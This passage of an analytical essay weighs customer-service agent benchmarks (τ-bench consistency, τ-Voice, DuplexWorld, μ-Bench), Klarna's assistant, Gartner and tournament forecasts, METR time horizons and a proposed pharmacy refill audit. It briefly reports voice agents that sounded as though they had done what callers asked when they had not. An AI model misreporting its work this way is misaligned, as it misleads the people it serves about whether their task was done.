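Rabanser's team chose this to separate reliability from ability, but it makes the headline finding easy to misread, as the Princeton scores for three models on the airline tasks show. The published percentages fit three runs of each task. With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if all the results agree and 1/9 if they are mixed, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the consistency score. The accuracy score then narrows down how many tasks the model got right every time.

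| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Mixed results | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Princeton HAL) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 tasks | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (Princeton HAL) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (Princeton HAL) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Whether reliability has improved depends on the measure. Outcome consistency, the Princeton measure, barely changed between Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, and GPT-5.5, from 2026. But pass^3, the share of tasks that a model gets right in all three attempts, rose from at most 12% to about 70%. An airline would care far more about that improvement.

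The study still identifies a real problem, because GPT-5.5 fails much less often than Claude 3 Haiku but its remaining failures are harder to anticipate. Claude 3 Haiku failed mostly on tasks that it always got wrong, and at most 23% of its failed runs were on tasks that it sometimes got right. For GPT-5.5, that share was between 44% and 63%. In terms of the two pharmacy lines described earlier, agents have become much better and somewhat less patchy, but a larger share of their remaining errors is erratic, and a company can't route those cases to staff in advance.

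These shares come from only 26 tasks, each run three times, so one task more or less would change them noticeably. The Princeton team also set up each test in only one way, and a different set-up might produce more consistent agents.

Rabanser's team accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs separate study. The phone-company scores above 98% suggest that a model can get close in one domain, though the bank scores suggest that this doesn't carry over to another.

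### What changes when the customer speaks

When customers phone instead of typing, an agent has to listen and speak at the same time. *τ-Voice* puts 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into spoken form, so researchers can compare voice and text agents on the same tasks.

The simulated caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so either can interrupt the other. In the "clean" version, callers have American accents and never interrupt. The "realistic" version adds other accents, traffic noise, coughing, gaps in the connection, and remarks the caller makes to someone else, such as "hold on". Simulated time pauses while the model playing the caller computes a reply, so a slow, capable model can play the caller without adding silence to the call.

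| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text, with time to reason (GPT-5) | 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | About 54% |
| Voice, clean calls | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic calls | 26–38% |

The best voice agent, from xAI, scored 47 points below the best text agent on realistic calls. About 31 of those points are the gap between text models that reason and text models that don't. Another three are the gap between text models that don't reason and the voice agent on clean speech, and the last 13 come from noise, accents and interruptions. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the lack of time to reason lowered this agent's score more than mishearing did. Google's agent had the smallest drop under realistic conditions, but it had scored lowest on clean calls.

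Hearing matters most at the start of a call, when the agent confirms the caller's identity. Sierra describes this as the main bottleneck because every later step depends on it. Accents alone reduced the clean score of xAI's agent by 38% but had almost no effect on Google's. A bank that tests a system only with its own staff could easily miss a problem that affects a large group of customers.

Barres, one of the test's designers, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months. The gap with reasoning models will be harder to close, because reasoning takes time and callers dislike silence. On the bank tasks, some text models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. A caller would probably hang up during the longer waits, though a chat customer may accept them.

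DuplexWorld, from Bhosale and colleagues, makes the calls harder. It covers banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and guiding a pedestrian through a city. In the first five, the caller has already tried self-service and failed, and the agent can't transfer the call and must realize on its own when to look up a rule. Five voice systems handled 3,825 conversations in total, and the best, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded 49% of the time.

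That figure depends heavily on strict grading. The same system left the records in the correct state, or the pedestrian in the right place, in 78% of conversations. So more than half of its failures reached the right final state but broke another requirement, such as taking the exact actions the researchers had specified. Some of these failures would matter to a bank, such as saying something the agent should have refused to say, but others might not matter to anyone.

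The choice of domain mattered even more. One system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% across the six settings. A forecast about "a narrow domain" should therefore name the domain, because a system may be ready for one kind of call and far from ready for another that sounds no harder.

Callers are also sometimes with other people. *μ-Bench*, published by Lin, Chen and colleagues in late November 2026, tests agents that serve several people at once. In one example, a family is on its way to the airport. A parent has to be there before ten, and a child interrupts to ask for a detour to a park. The agent has to check whether there is time and get the parent's approval before changing the route.

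A session counts as a success only if the agent meets every person's goal and protects everyone's private information. The best systems succeeded in 65% of sessions with tools and 62% without. Models with downloadable weights succeeded in less than 20%, and the capable systems did worse with larger groups. These scores are higher than τ-Voice's, but the tasks, systems and grading all differ, so they don't show that voice agents improved between March and November. A bank's voice agent would face a smaller version of this problem if a couple called on speakerphone, since one of them may not have authority over the account.

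### Klarna: 700 agents' work, then a return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the most widely quoted claim for a deployed customer-service agent. In a press release of 27 February 2024, it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. The company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and problems took under two minutes to resolve instead of 11.

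Four months later, Yao's team found that GPT-4o failed nearly four in ten of their shop tasks. Both results can be true, because the researchers wrote tasks with hidden conflicts, like Mei Davis's, while many of Klarna's customers presumably asked simple questions, such as when a payment was due. Klarna's customers could also ask to speak to a person.

Klarna's own figures hint at easy conversations. If 700 agents each work 160 hours a month, they have

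$$\frac{700 \times 160 \times 60}{2{,}300{,}000} \approx 2.9$$

minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, far less than the 11 minutes that Klarna gave for resolving a problem before. Staff may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. But it could also mean that the assistant took the shorter inquiries, and then the drop from 11 minutes to two would partly reflect which customers it served.

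The share of chats an assistant handles is roughly the share completed without human help, so it doesn't establish that the answers were right. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, because customers who get a wrong answer often come back. But some give up, and Klarna didn't publish an accuracy rate from a graded sample of chats.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost in organizing its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using the assistant, though many commentators took the news as an admission that the assistant had failed. That November, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, an expansion that, like Taco Bell's, came shortly after public doubts.

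Siemiatkowski's remarks are evidence that the 2024 satisfaction figures were an incomplete measure of service quality. Average satisfaction can stay level while customers with unusual problems get worse service, especially if most customers only want to know a payment date. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the later ones include figures for difficult cases.

Klarna isn't unusual in this. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write that no published standard specifies how a financial company should describe what its agent may do in a form others can test. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. His team proposes that companies make a limited claim about each installed system, covering its permitted actions and the controls around it. The claim would expire after a set period or a major change, such as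 a new model. An agent that failed a safety minimum couldn't qualify, even if its average score was high.

Under such a scheme, a τ-bench score would count as evidence about a model, but the bank would still have to test its own system with its own rules and tools. Without such a scheme, outsiders have to rely on what each company says about itself.

### Gartner's dates

In August 2022, before ChatGPT, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that AI would automate one in ten customer-service agent interactions by 2026, up from an estimated 1.6%, and save $80 billion in labor costs that year. In March 2025, it predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help by 2029, and that half of the organizations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027.

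The two forecasts from 2025 are compatible, because a company can automate most of its common requests and still need nearly as many people if the remaining requests take most of the time or if easier service leads customers to make more requests. Klarna, for example, increased its assistant's workload and recruited people in the same year.

The 80% forecast is less sweeping than it sounds because it covers only "common" issues. If these make up 60% of all inquiries, resolving 80% of them would automate

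$$0.60 \times 0.80 = 48\%$$

of the total. That would still be a large change from one in ten, the level Gartner had expected for 2026. But a company could also count only password resets and delivery dates as common, and reach 80% with fairly simple software.

"Resolve" is as ambiguous here as in companies' own reports, and Gartner's announcement didn't specify who would check the answers or how many companies had to reach 80%.

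Gartner's 2022 forecast is due now and is hard to settle for similar reasons. Klarna automated more than one in ten interactions within a month, but it is one company with a young, online customer base, and the forecast covered contact centers worldwide. Settling it would require counting automated interactions again, using whatever method produced the 1.6% figure.

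## How organised forecasts of AI progress have scored

Organised forecasting exercises avoid most of the trouble with settling Gartner's predictions, because the organisers write the resolution criteria in advance, participants answer in numbers, and someone publishes the results. Most of the AI questions with known answers concern test scores. A few concern money, risk or public opinion, which are closer to the question of when a company would trust a machine to answer its phones.

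### A forecast of 12.7% and a score of 50.3%

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the prediction site Hypermind to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, later became milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. They also badly underestimated the MMLU score. Steinhardt said that he and the experts he had talked to had expected slower progress too.

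That July, he published his own forecasts for June 2023, as probability distributions over the possible scores. MATH reached 69.6%, his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. MMLU reached 86.4%, his 66th percentile. He had therefore expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. Metaculus users did about as well, or a little better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was again far above anything they thought likely. Their mid-July median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

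Two questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but Steinhardt's published reasoning helps explain why he did well. He could easily imagine the improvements he could name adding 14 points to the MATH score, bringing it to about 64%. His median forecast was above 69.6%, so he had apparently also allowed for improvements he couldn't identify.

He needed that room because he had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data. He later guessed that the largest single gain, about eight points, came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which he hadn't really considered. Forecasters who count only the improvements they know about tend to expect too little progress.

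### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually about politics and economics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

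| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more each time. In the tournament's first round, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They hadn't taken account of Minerva, which had just reached 50%.

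The experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Calculated the same way as in that bet, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.9 bits better than the experts' forecast and 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters'.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. This may be because a benchmark record requires only one good result from one laboratory, while cheap hydrogen requires companies to build plants. Automating a phone line requires both a capable model and a company willing to install it, so a forecaster could expect the model too late and the installation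 too soon.

Across the 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The no-change rule did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, but it would have failed badly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot but still didn't beat the trend rule. Barnett also learned from his lost bet that the trend rule is hard to beat.

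### Metaculus users on benchmarks, chips and papers

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. They asked for quantities, such as a benchmark score or the number of papers in a subfield. On Metaculus's scale for such questions, someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range gets a log score of zero, and higher is better. (On the scale for yes-or-no questions described earlier, zero is perfect.)

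The AI forecasts scored 0.701 on average, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. About 30% of them did worse than spreading probability evenly across the possible outcomes would have. Neither prize money nor larger crowds prevented this. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so the AI questions may have been harder.

Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and perhaps economic indicators such as technology companies' market value.

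Open Philanthropy's analyst saw AI improving faster than forecasters expected and its practical effects coming more slowly, but doubted some of the evidence for this pattern. Several computing questions were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines. Most of the answers also came in before ChatGPT had changed much.

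### Four hundred forecasts of 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, the same people forecast both benchmarks and practical effects, which allows a cleaner comparison. The 421 participants signed up mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. The research group Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

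| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
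| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first five rows look good for the forecasters. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, clearly underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right on two. Epoch AI first judged the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", when the best known score was 66.3%. Correcting that score to 72.6% doubled the error to nearly 13 percentage points.

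The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were roughly 30 points too low and those made after it were about 10 points too high, so the overall median fell between them, close to the actual result.

Some participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores on Cybench in case these attracted scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. Anyone who forecasts customer-service accuracy from published figures has to forecast both too.

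Participants did worse on the practical questions, expecting too little revenue and too much public concern. They were among the most enthusiastic forecasters, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. This was partly because the forecast started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of those medians is

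$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than saying 50% each time.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of these ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, and 65% did for revenue and public concern. Participants seem to have known roughly how uncertain to be about benchmark scores, which have a history they can look up, but they were overconfident about revenue and public concern. Revenue is the closest of these questions to commercial use, but it doesn't measure how often a product gets things wrong.

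### Twelve public claims

Forecasts made outside surveys and tournaments have scored quite differently. Taylor checked 12 public claims about 2025, mostly posts and remarks by people who work on AI or write about it. One was right, one was partly right, and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten predicted faster progress than occurred. The exception was Taylor's own 2023 guess that language models would still struggle with a kind of word puzzle.

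One person expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Another predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

But the sample can't establish how often informed people expect progress to be faster than it is. Taylor calls it a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI. People who expect little change over the next year have little reason to post about it. She also prefers specific, near-term claims because they are easier to check. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, cautious and excited people answered the same questions, and their benchmark forecasts were more often too slow than too fast.

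Few of the claims included a probability, so most have no score. One exception was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in 2025. This didn't happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36, which is poor but much better than the score of 1 for a prediction made with certainty.

### How long a task AI can finish four times in five

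Benchmarks become less useful as models approach 100%, so forecasters have increasingly turned to the time horizon, a measure with no maximum score. It measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure.

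METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. An 80% horizon of three hours means the agent should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours, though the agent may need only a few minutes.

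The choice of percentage makes an enormous difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58. Continuing the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

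The seven-second figure is calculated, not measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The calculation still shows that a 50% horizon is little help in judging whether a system "almost never gets it wrong". METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, but from a much lower starting point.

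A single horizon also combines tasks of very different difficulty. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These results combine the patterns of the patchy and erratic pharmacy lines described earlier.

### The panel's forecast for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

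On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a reading of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go.

The forecasts were low even by the standard of past trends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days since 2019, or 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon kept to the slower pace from April 20, it would reach

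$$1.5 \times 2^{255/196} \approx 3.7 \text{ hours}$$

by the end of December. At the faster pace, it would reach 5.8. The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the superforecasters gave 2028. Starting from the May reading, even the slower trend gets there around February 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, she forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

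METR's tasks can't show whether she was right the second time. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the set contains too few long tasks. The January revision of the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. In August, the May figure was still the newest in METR's log of updates.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new round added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results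 useful.

One of the claims Taylor collected shows why forecasts should specify a success rate. It was that models would be able to work independently for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true in February if a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks is enough. At 80%, the best measurement by the deadline was less than half the required eight hours.

### How much the horizon can tell a business

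The panel's medians differ by half an hour at most, and the measure isn't that precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the May reading, that gives a range from 1 hour 21 minutes to just over seven hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done, so a forecaster can trust the trend more than any single reading.

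The trend is less informative for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Many customer service calls to a bank or an airline fall in that range. If the same holds for them, a call's length is a poor guide to whether an AI agent will handle it correctly, and the company's rules and the customer's accent may matter more.

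Software tasks that a computer can grade are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimates from models' scores on other benchmarks that the best 80% horizon on METR-style tasks was 26.7 hours at the start of September. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its real internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

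The ratios are less extreme, at 33 and 41, when Naam compares estimates for the same models. Critics have also told him that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the real-work figures, and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of both. Even so, the gap is large enough that the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours, which looks too low on METR's tasks, would have been much too high for the work that AI does reliably inside OpenAI.

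## The cases compared, and one forecast worked through

The table lists the main predictions and bets by date. "Test" marks a forecast that depended on a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks, and "service" marks one about machines serving the public.

| Forecaster and date | Criterion | Kind | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test | Other | Kurzweil: by the end of 2029 | No pass yet | Open |
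| Grace's survey, 2016 | Phone banking as good as bank staff | Service | Even chance by 2022, or 2024 with both framings | Not by early 2023, arguable now | Too fast for 2022 |
| Brooks, 2018 | The public has an agent with long-term context | Other | 2025 | ChatGPT could search past chats from April 2025 | None, though Brooks says too fast |
| McDonald's, June 2021 | Voice ordering at drive-throughs | Service | In about five years | Five US restaurants testing it in June 2026 | Too fast for McDonald's |
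| Hypermind, August 2021 | Best MATH score in June 2022 | Test | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Test | 8% and at least 16% | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by 2026 | Test | Better than even | At least two reached | Too slow |
| Alexander, June 2022 | An image model gets three of five prompts right | Test | By June 2025 | Reached by December 2024, on his count | None |
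| Metaculus users, 2022 | A model wins Alexander's bet by the end of 2023 | Test | 90% | The best model got two prompts | Too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Test | 2.3% | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Gartner, August 2022 | AI automates one in ten service interactions | Service | By 2026 | No agreed count | Unknown |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI earns As on five of six midterms by 2029 | Test | Better than even | An A within three months | Too slow, though not yet settled |
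| Taco Bell, July 2024 | Voice AI in "hundreds" of restaurants | Service | By the end of 2024 | More than 500 by August 2025 | None visible |
| AI Digest survey, late 2024 | Five benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | Test | A median for each | Two higher, one lower, two about equal | Mixed |
| Brundage against Marcus, December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten hard tasks | Other | Brundage: by the end of 2027 | No ruling yet | Open |
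| Gartner, March 2025 | AI resolves 80% of common service issues | Service | By 2029 | Not due | Open |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest task that AI finishes four times in five | Test | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May | Probably too slow |

### Too slow on tests, too fast on services?

Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI on tests and overestimated it in public service. The claim about tests holds up fairly well, since five of the nine test forecasts were too slow and the expert panel's will probably prove too slow as well.

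Those five errors overlap, though. Three of the forecasts were wrong about Olympiad gold and two about MATH scores, so a few surprises in mathematics account for most of the misses. The clearest exception is the picture bet, where Metaculus users were 90% sure of a result that took about a year longer. One of the public claims Taylor checked, about Humanity's Last Exam, was also much too fast.

The claim about services is much weaker. Only two of the five service forecasts were too fast, and both are defensible. Kempczinski's was about right if he meant the whole industry, and the phone banking date moves from 2022 to 2024 if both framings are counted. Taco Bell apparently met its target, and it is too early to score Gartner's two forecasts.

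Only the phone banking item and Gartner's 2025 forecast require the service to get things right, and neither has clearly come true. The other three only count restaurants or automated conversations. There is little evidence about how forecasts of reliable service turn out, because hardly anyone has made one that an outsider could check.

The direction of error also depends on who made the forecast. Caplan and Barnett took the skeptical side of their bets, while McDonald's and Taco Bell were describing their own plans. This is less of a problem for the test results, because Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters had no such position to defend and still predicted slower progress than occurred.

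### What a bet can't measure

A bet happens only if two people disagree and both are willing to risk something. Caplan, asked on Twitter in 2013 why supporters of betting don't bet more, replied that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). Tournament organisers don't have to find an opponent for each question, so they can cover a subject more evenly. But they prefer questions with a published answer, and have asked far more about benchmark scores than about refunds.

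Organised forecasts also produce many more results. Each bet in the table yields one result, sometimes after years, while the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 questions from a single tournament and Open Philanthropy could score 69. Organised forecasts draw on more people, too, since a private bet combines only what two people know. An *Asterisk* article that Climateer Invest (2026) reposted traces the case for prediction markets to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people.

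The difference in clarity is smaller than one might expect. Organisers usually write the rules before anyone answers, but Metaculus still had to call its Loebner Prize question ambiguous. Kapor and Kurzweil wrote several pages of rules but did not say how many trials the computer must pass.

Having money at stake gives bettors a reason to be careful, but also to want a particular result. Tyler Cowen, an economist who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, complained that betting "produces a celebratory mindset in the victor". Alexander's announcement that he had won a three-year bet in three months is a fair example.

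Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes Tabarrok's solution to this problem. The newspaper would bet part of the election forecaster Nate Silver's salary at the odds his model implied. It would choose the side at random and tell him which only after the election, so the bet would give him no reason to prefer either candidate.

Tabarrok thought Silver would also care a great deal about accuracy, which is true only if Silver dislikes risk. Suppose the bet is on a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and its price in dollars is the probability he stated. If chance decides whether he buys or sells the ticket, he breaks even on average whatever probability he states. But the square of his gain or loss is his Brier score for that event, so better forecasts would make his gains and losses smaller.

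Most bets have no Brier score because the stakes only limit what probability each person could have had in mind. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet is an exception because both named a probability. For the others, readers know who won but can only guess how much credit the winner deserves.

One win at even odds deserves very little. Suppose half of all bettors are skilled and win 60% of their even-money bets, while the other half win 50%. After one win, the chance that a bettor is skilled is

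$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 55\%,$$

up from 50% before the bet.

Caplan accepts this. In *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, he calls most single bets "only marginally" informative and compares a long record to a tennis ranking. When he wrote it, he had won 14 out of 14 bets. On the same assumptions, that record multiplies the odds that he is skilled by (0.6/0.5)^14, or about 13, which raises the chance to 93%. One loss after that would lower it only to 91%. So Barnett's likely win shouldn't much change anyone's opinion of Caplan as a bettor. It counts for more against his views on AI, which a bet on unemployment didn't test.

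A betting record also depends on who accepts the bets. According to a reader's summary on Econlib, Cowen objected that Caplan's wins would be informative only if he could consistently beat the market, rather than individuals.

Bets are better than surveys at making two people find out where they disagree. Christiano and Yudkowsky had very different ideas about how AI would arrive, but their forecasts for the Olympiad were only eight percentage points apart, at 8% and 16%. Vitor's claim that image models lacked an internal model of the world became a question of whether they could draw a raven with a key in its mouth. Someone answering a survey can enter 20% without learning why another person entered 60%, unless the organisers make them argue, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

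Cowen worried that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It), Caplan concludes that it mainly taxes people who think aloud and then refuse to back down when given good reasons to. Barnett did back down, and his account of what he overlooked in each milestone is more useful to other forecasters than the result of the bet.

### A refill line that anyone could judge

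The pharmacy refill line is a good subject for a forecast of both public use and accuracy. Companies already sell systems that handle these calls, and Lumistry (2026) announced one in April to replace pharmacies' phone trees. Retell AI, another supplier, describes a typical call in which the agent takes the caller's name, date of birth, callback number, medication and pharmacy, then reads the request back. Clinical questions go to a pharmacist. Omind's *Fixing the Call Volume That Burns Out Pharmacy Teams* adds checks on the number of refills left, the last fill date and the patient's insurance.

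The forecast is for the first date on which a refill line meets all of these conditions:

- A pharmacy chain has used it for all refill calls at 50 or more pharmacies for at least three months. Callers speak freely in English.
- An auditor with no stake in the chain or the supplier picks 2,000 of those calls at random, including calls in which the customer hung up.
- A call fails if the agent orders the wrong drug or strength, uses the wrong patient's record, breaks a refill rule, answers a clinical question, or tells the caller something false about the order. Abandoning a valid request also counts as a failure.
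- Passing a call to staff isn't a failure, but the agent must finish at least 80% of routine refills without any human help, including help from remote workers.
- No more than ten of the 2,000 calls fail, which is 0.5%.

A forecast is void if nobody has carried out such an audit by its deadline. If a missing audit counted as a failure, a company could make the forecast fail by keeping its recordings private.

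OpenAI recommends that testers follow a request from what the caller meant to the tools the agent used, the final state of the records and what the agent told the caller. The auditor would have to do the same, and phone the customer if the recording left any doubt about which drug they wanted.

The callers have to be real customers. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) found real human speech in only five of 21 tests of whether voice agents take the right action. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which re-examined τ-bench, warns that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

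Customer satisfaction isn't among the conditions because callers can like a system that doesn't complete their task. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test where paid participants talked to two unidentified voice agents and chose the one they preferred. The favourite, a Google model, completed only 74.6% of the tasks. Some agents sounded as though they had done what the caller asked when they hadn't.

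A sample of 2,000 is large enough to catch most bad systems. A line with a true failure rate of 1% would average 20 failures and have about a 1% chance of passing. A line with a rate of 0.25% would pass 99% of the time. A line exactly at the 0.5% threshold would pass a little more than half the time, so a supplier would want a lower rate than that before inviting the auditor.

The 0.5% target is an assumption, and no regulator or pharmacy body has set it. It is strict because, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

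### How many halvings?

If the failure rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the time needed to reach a target is

$$\text{time} = \text{halving time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{current failure rate}}{\text{target}}\right).$$

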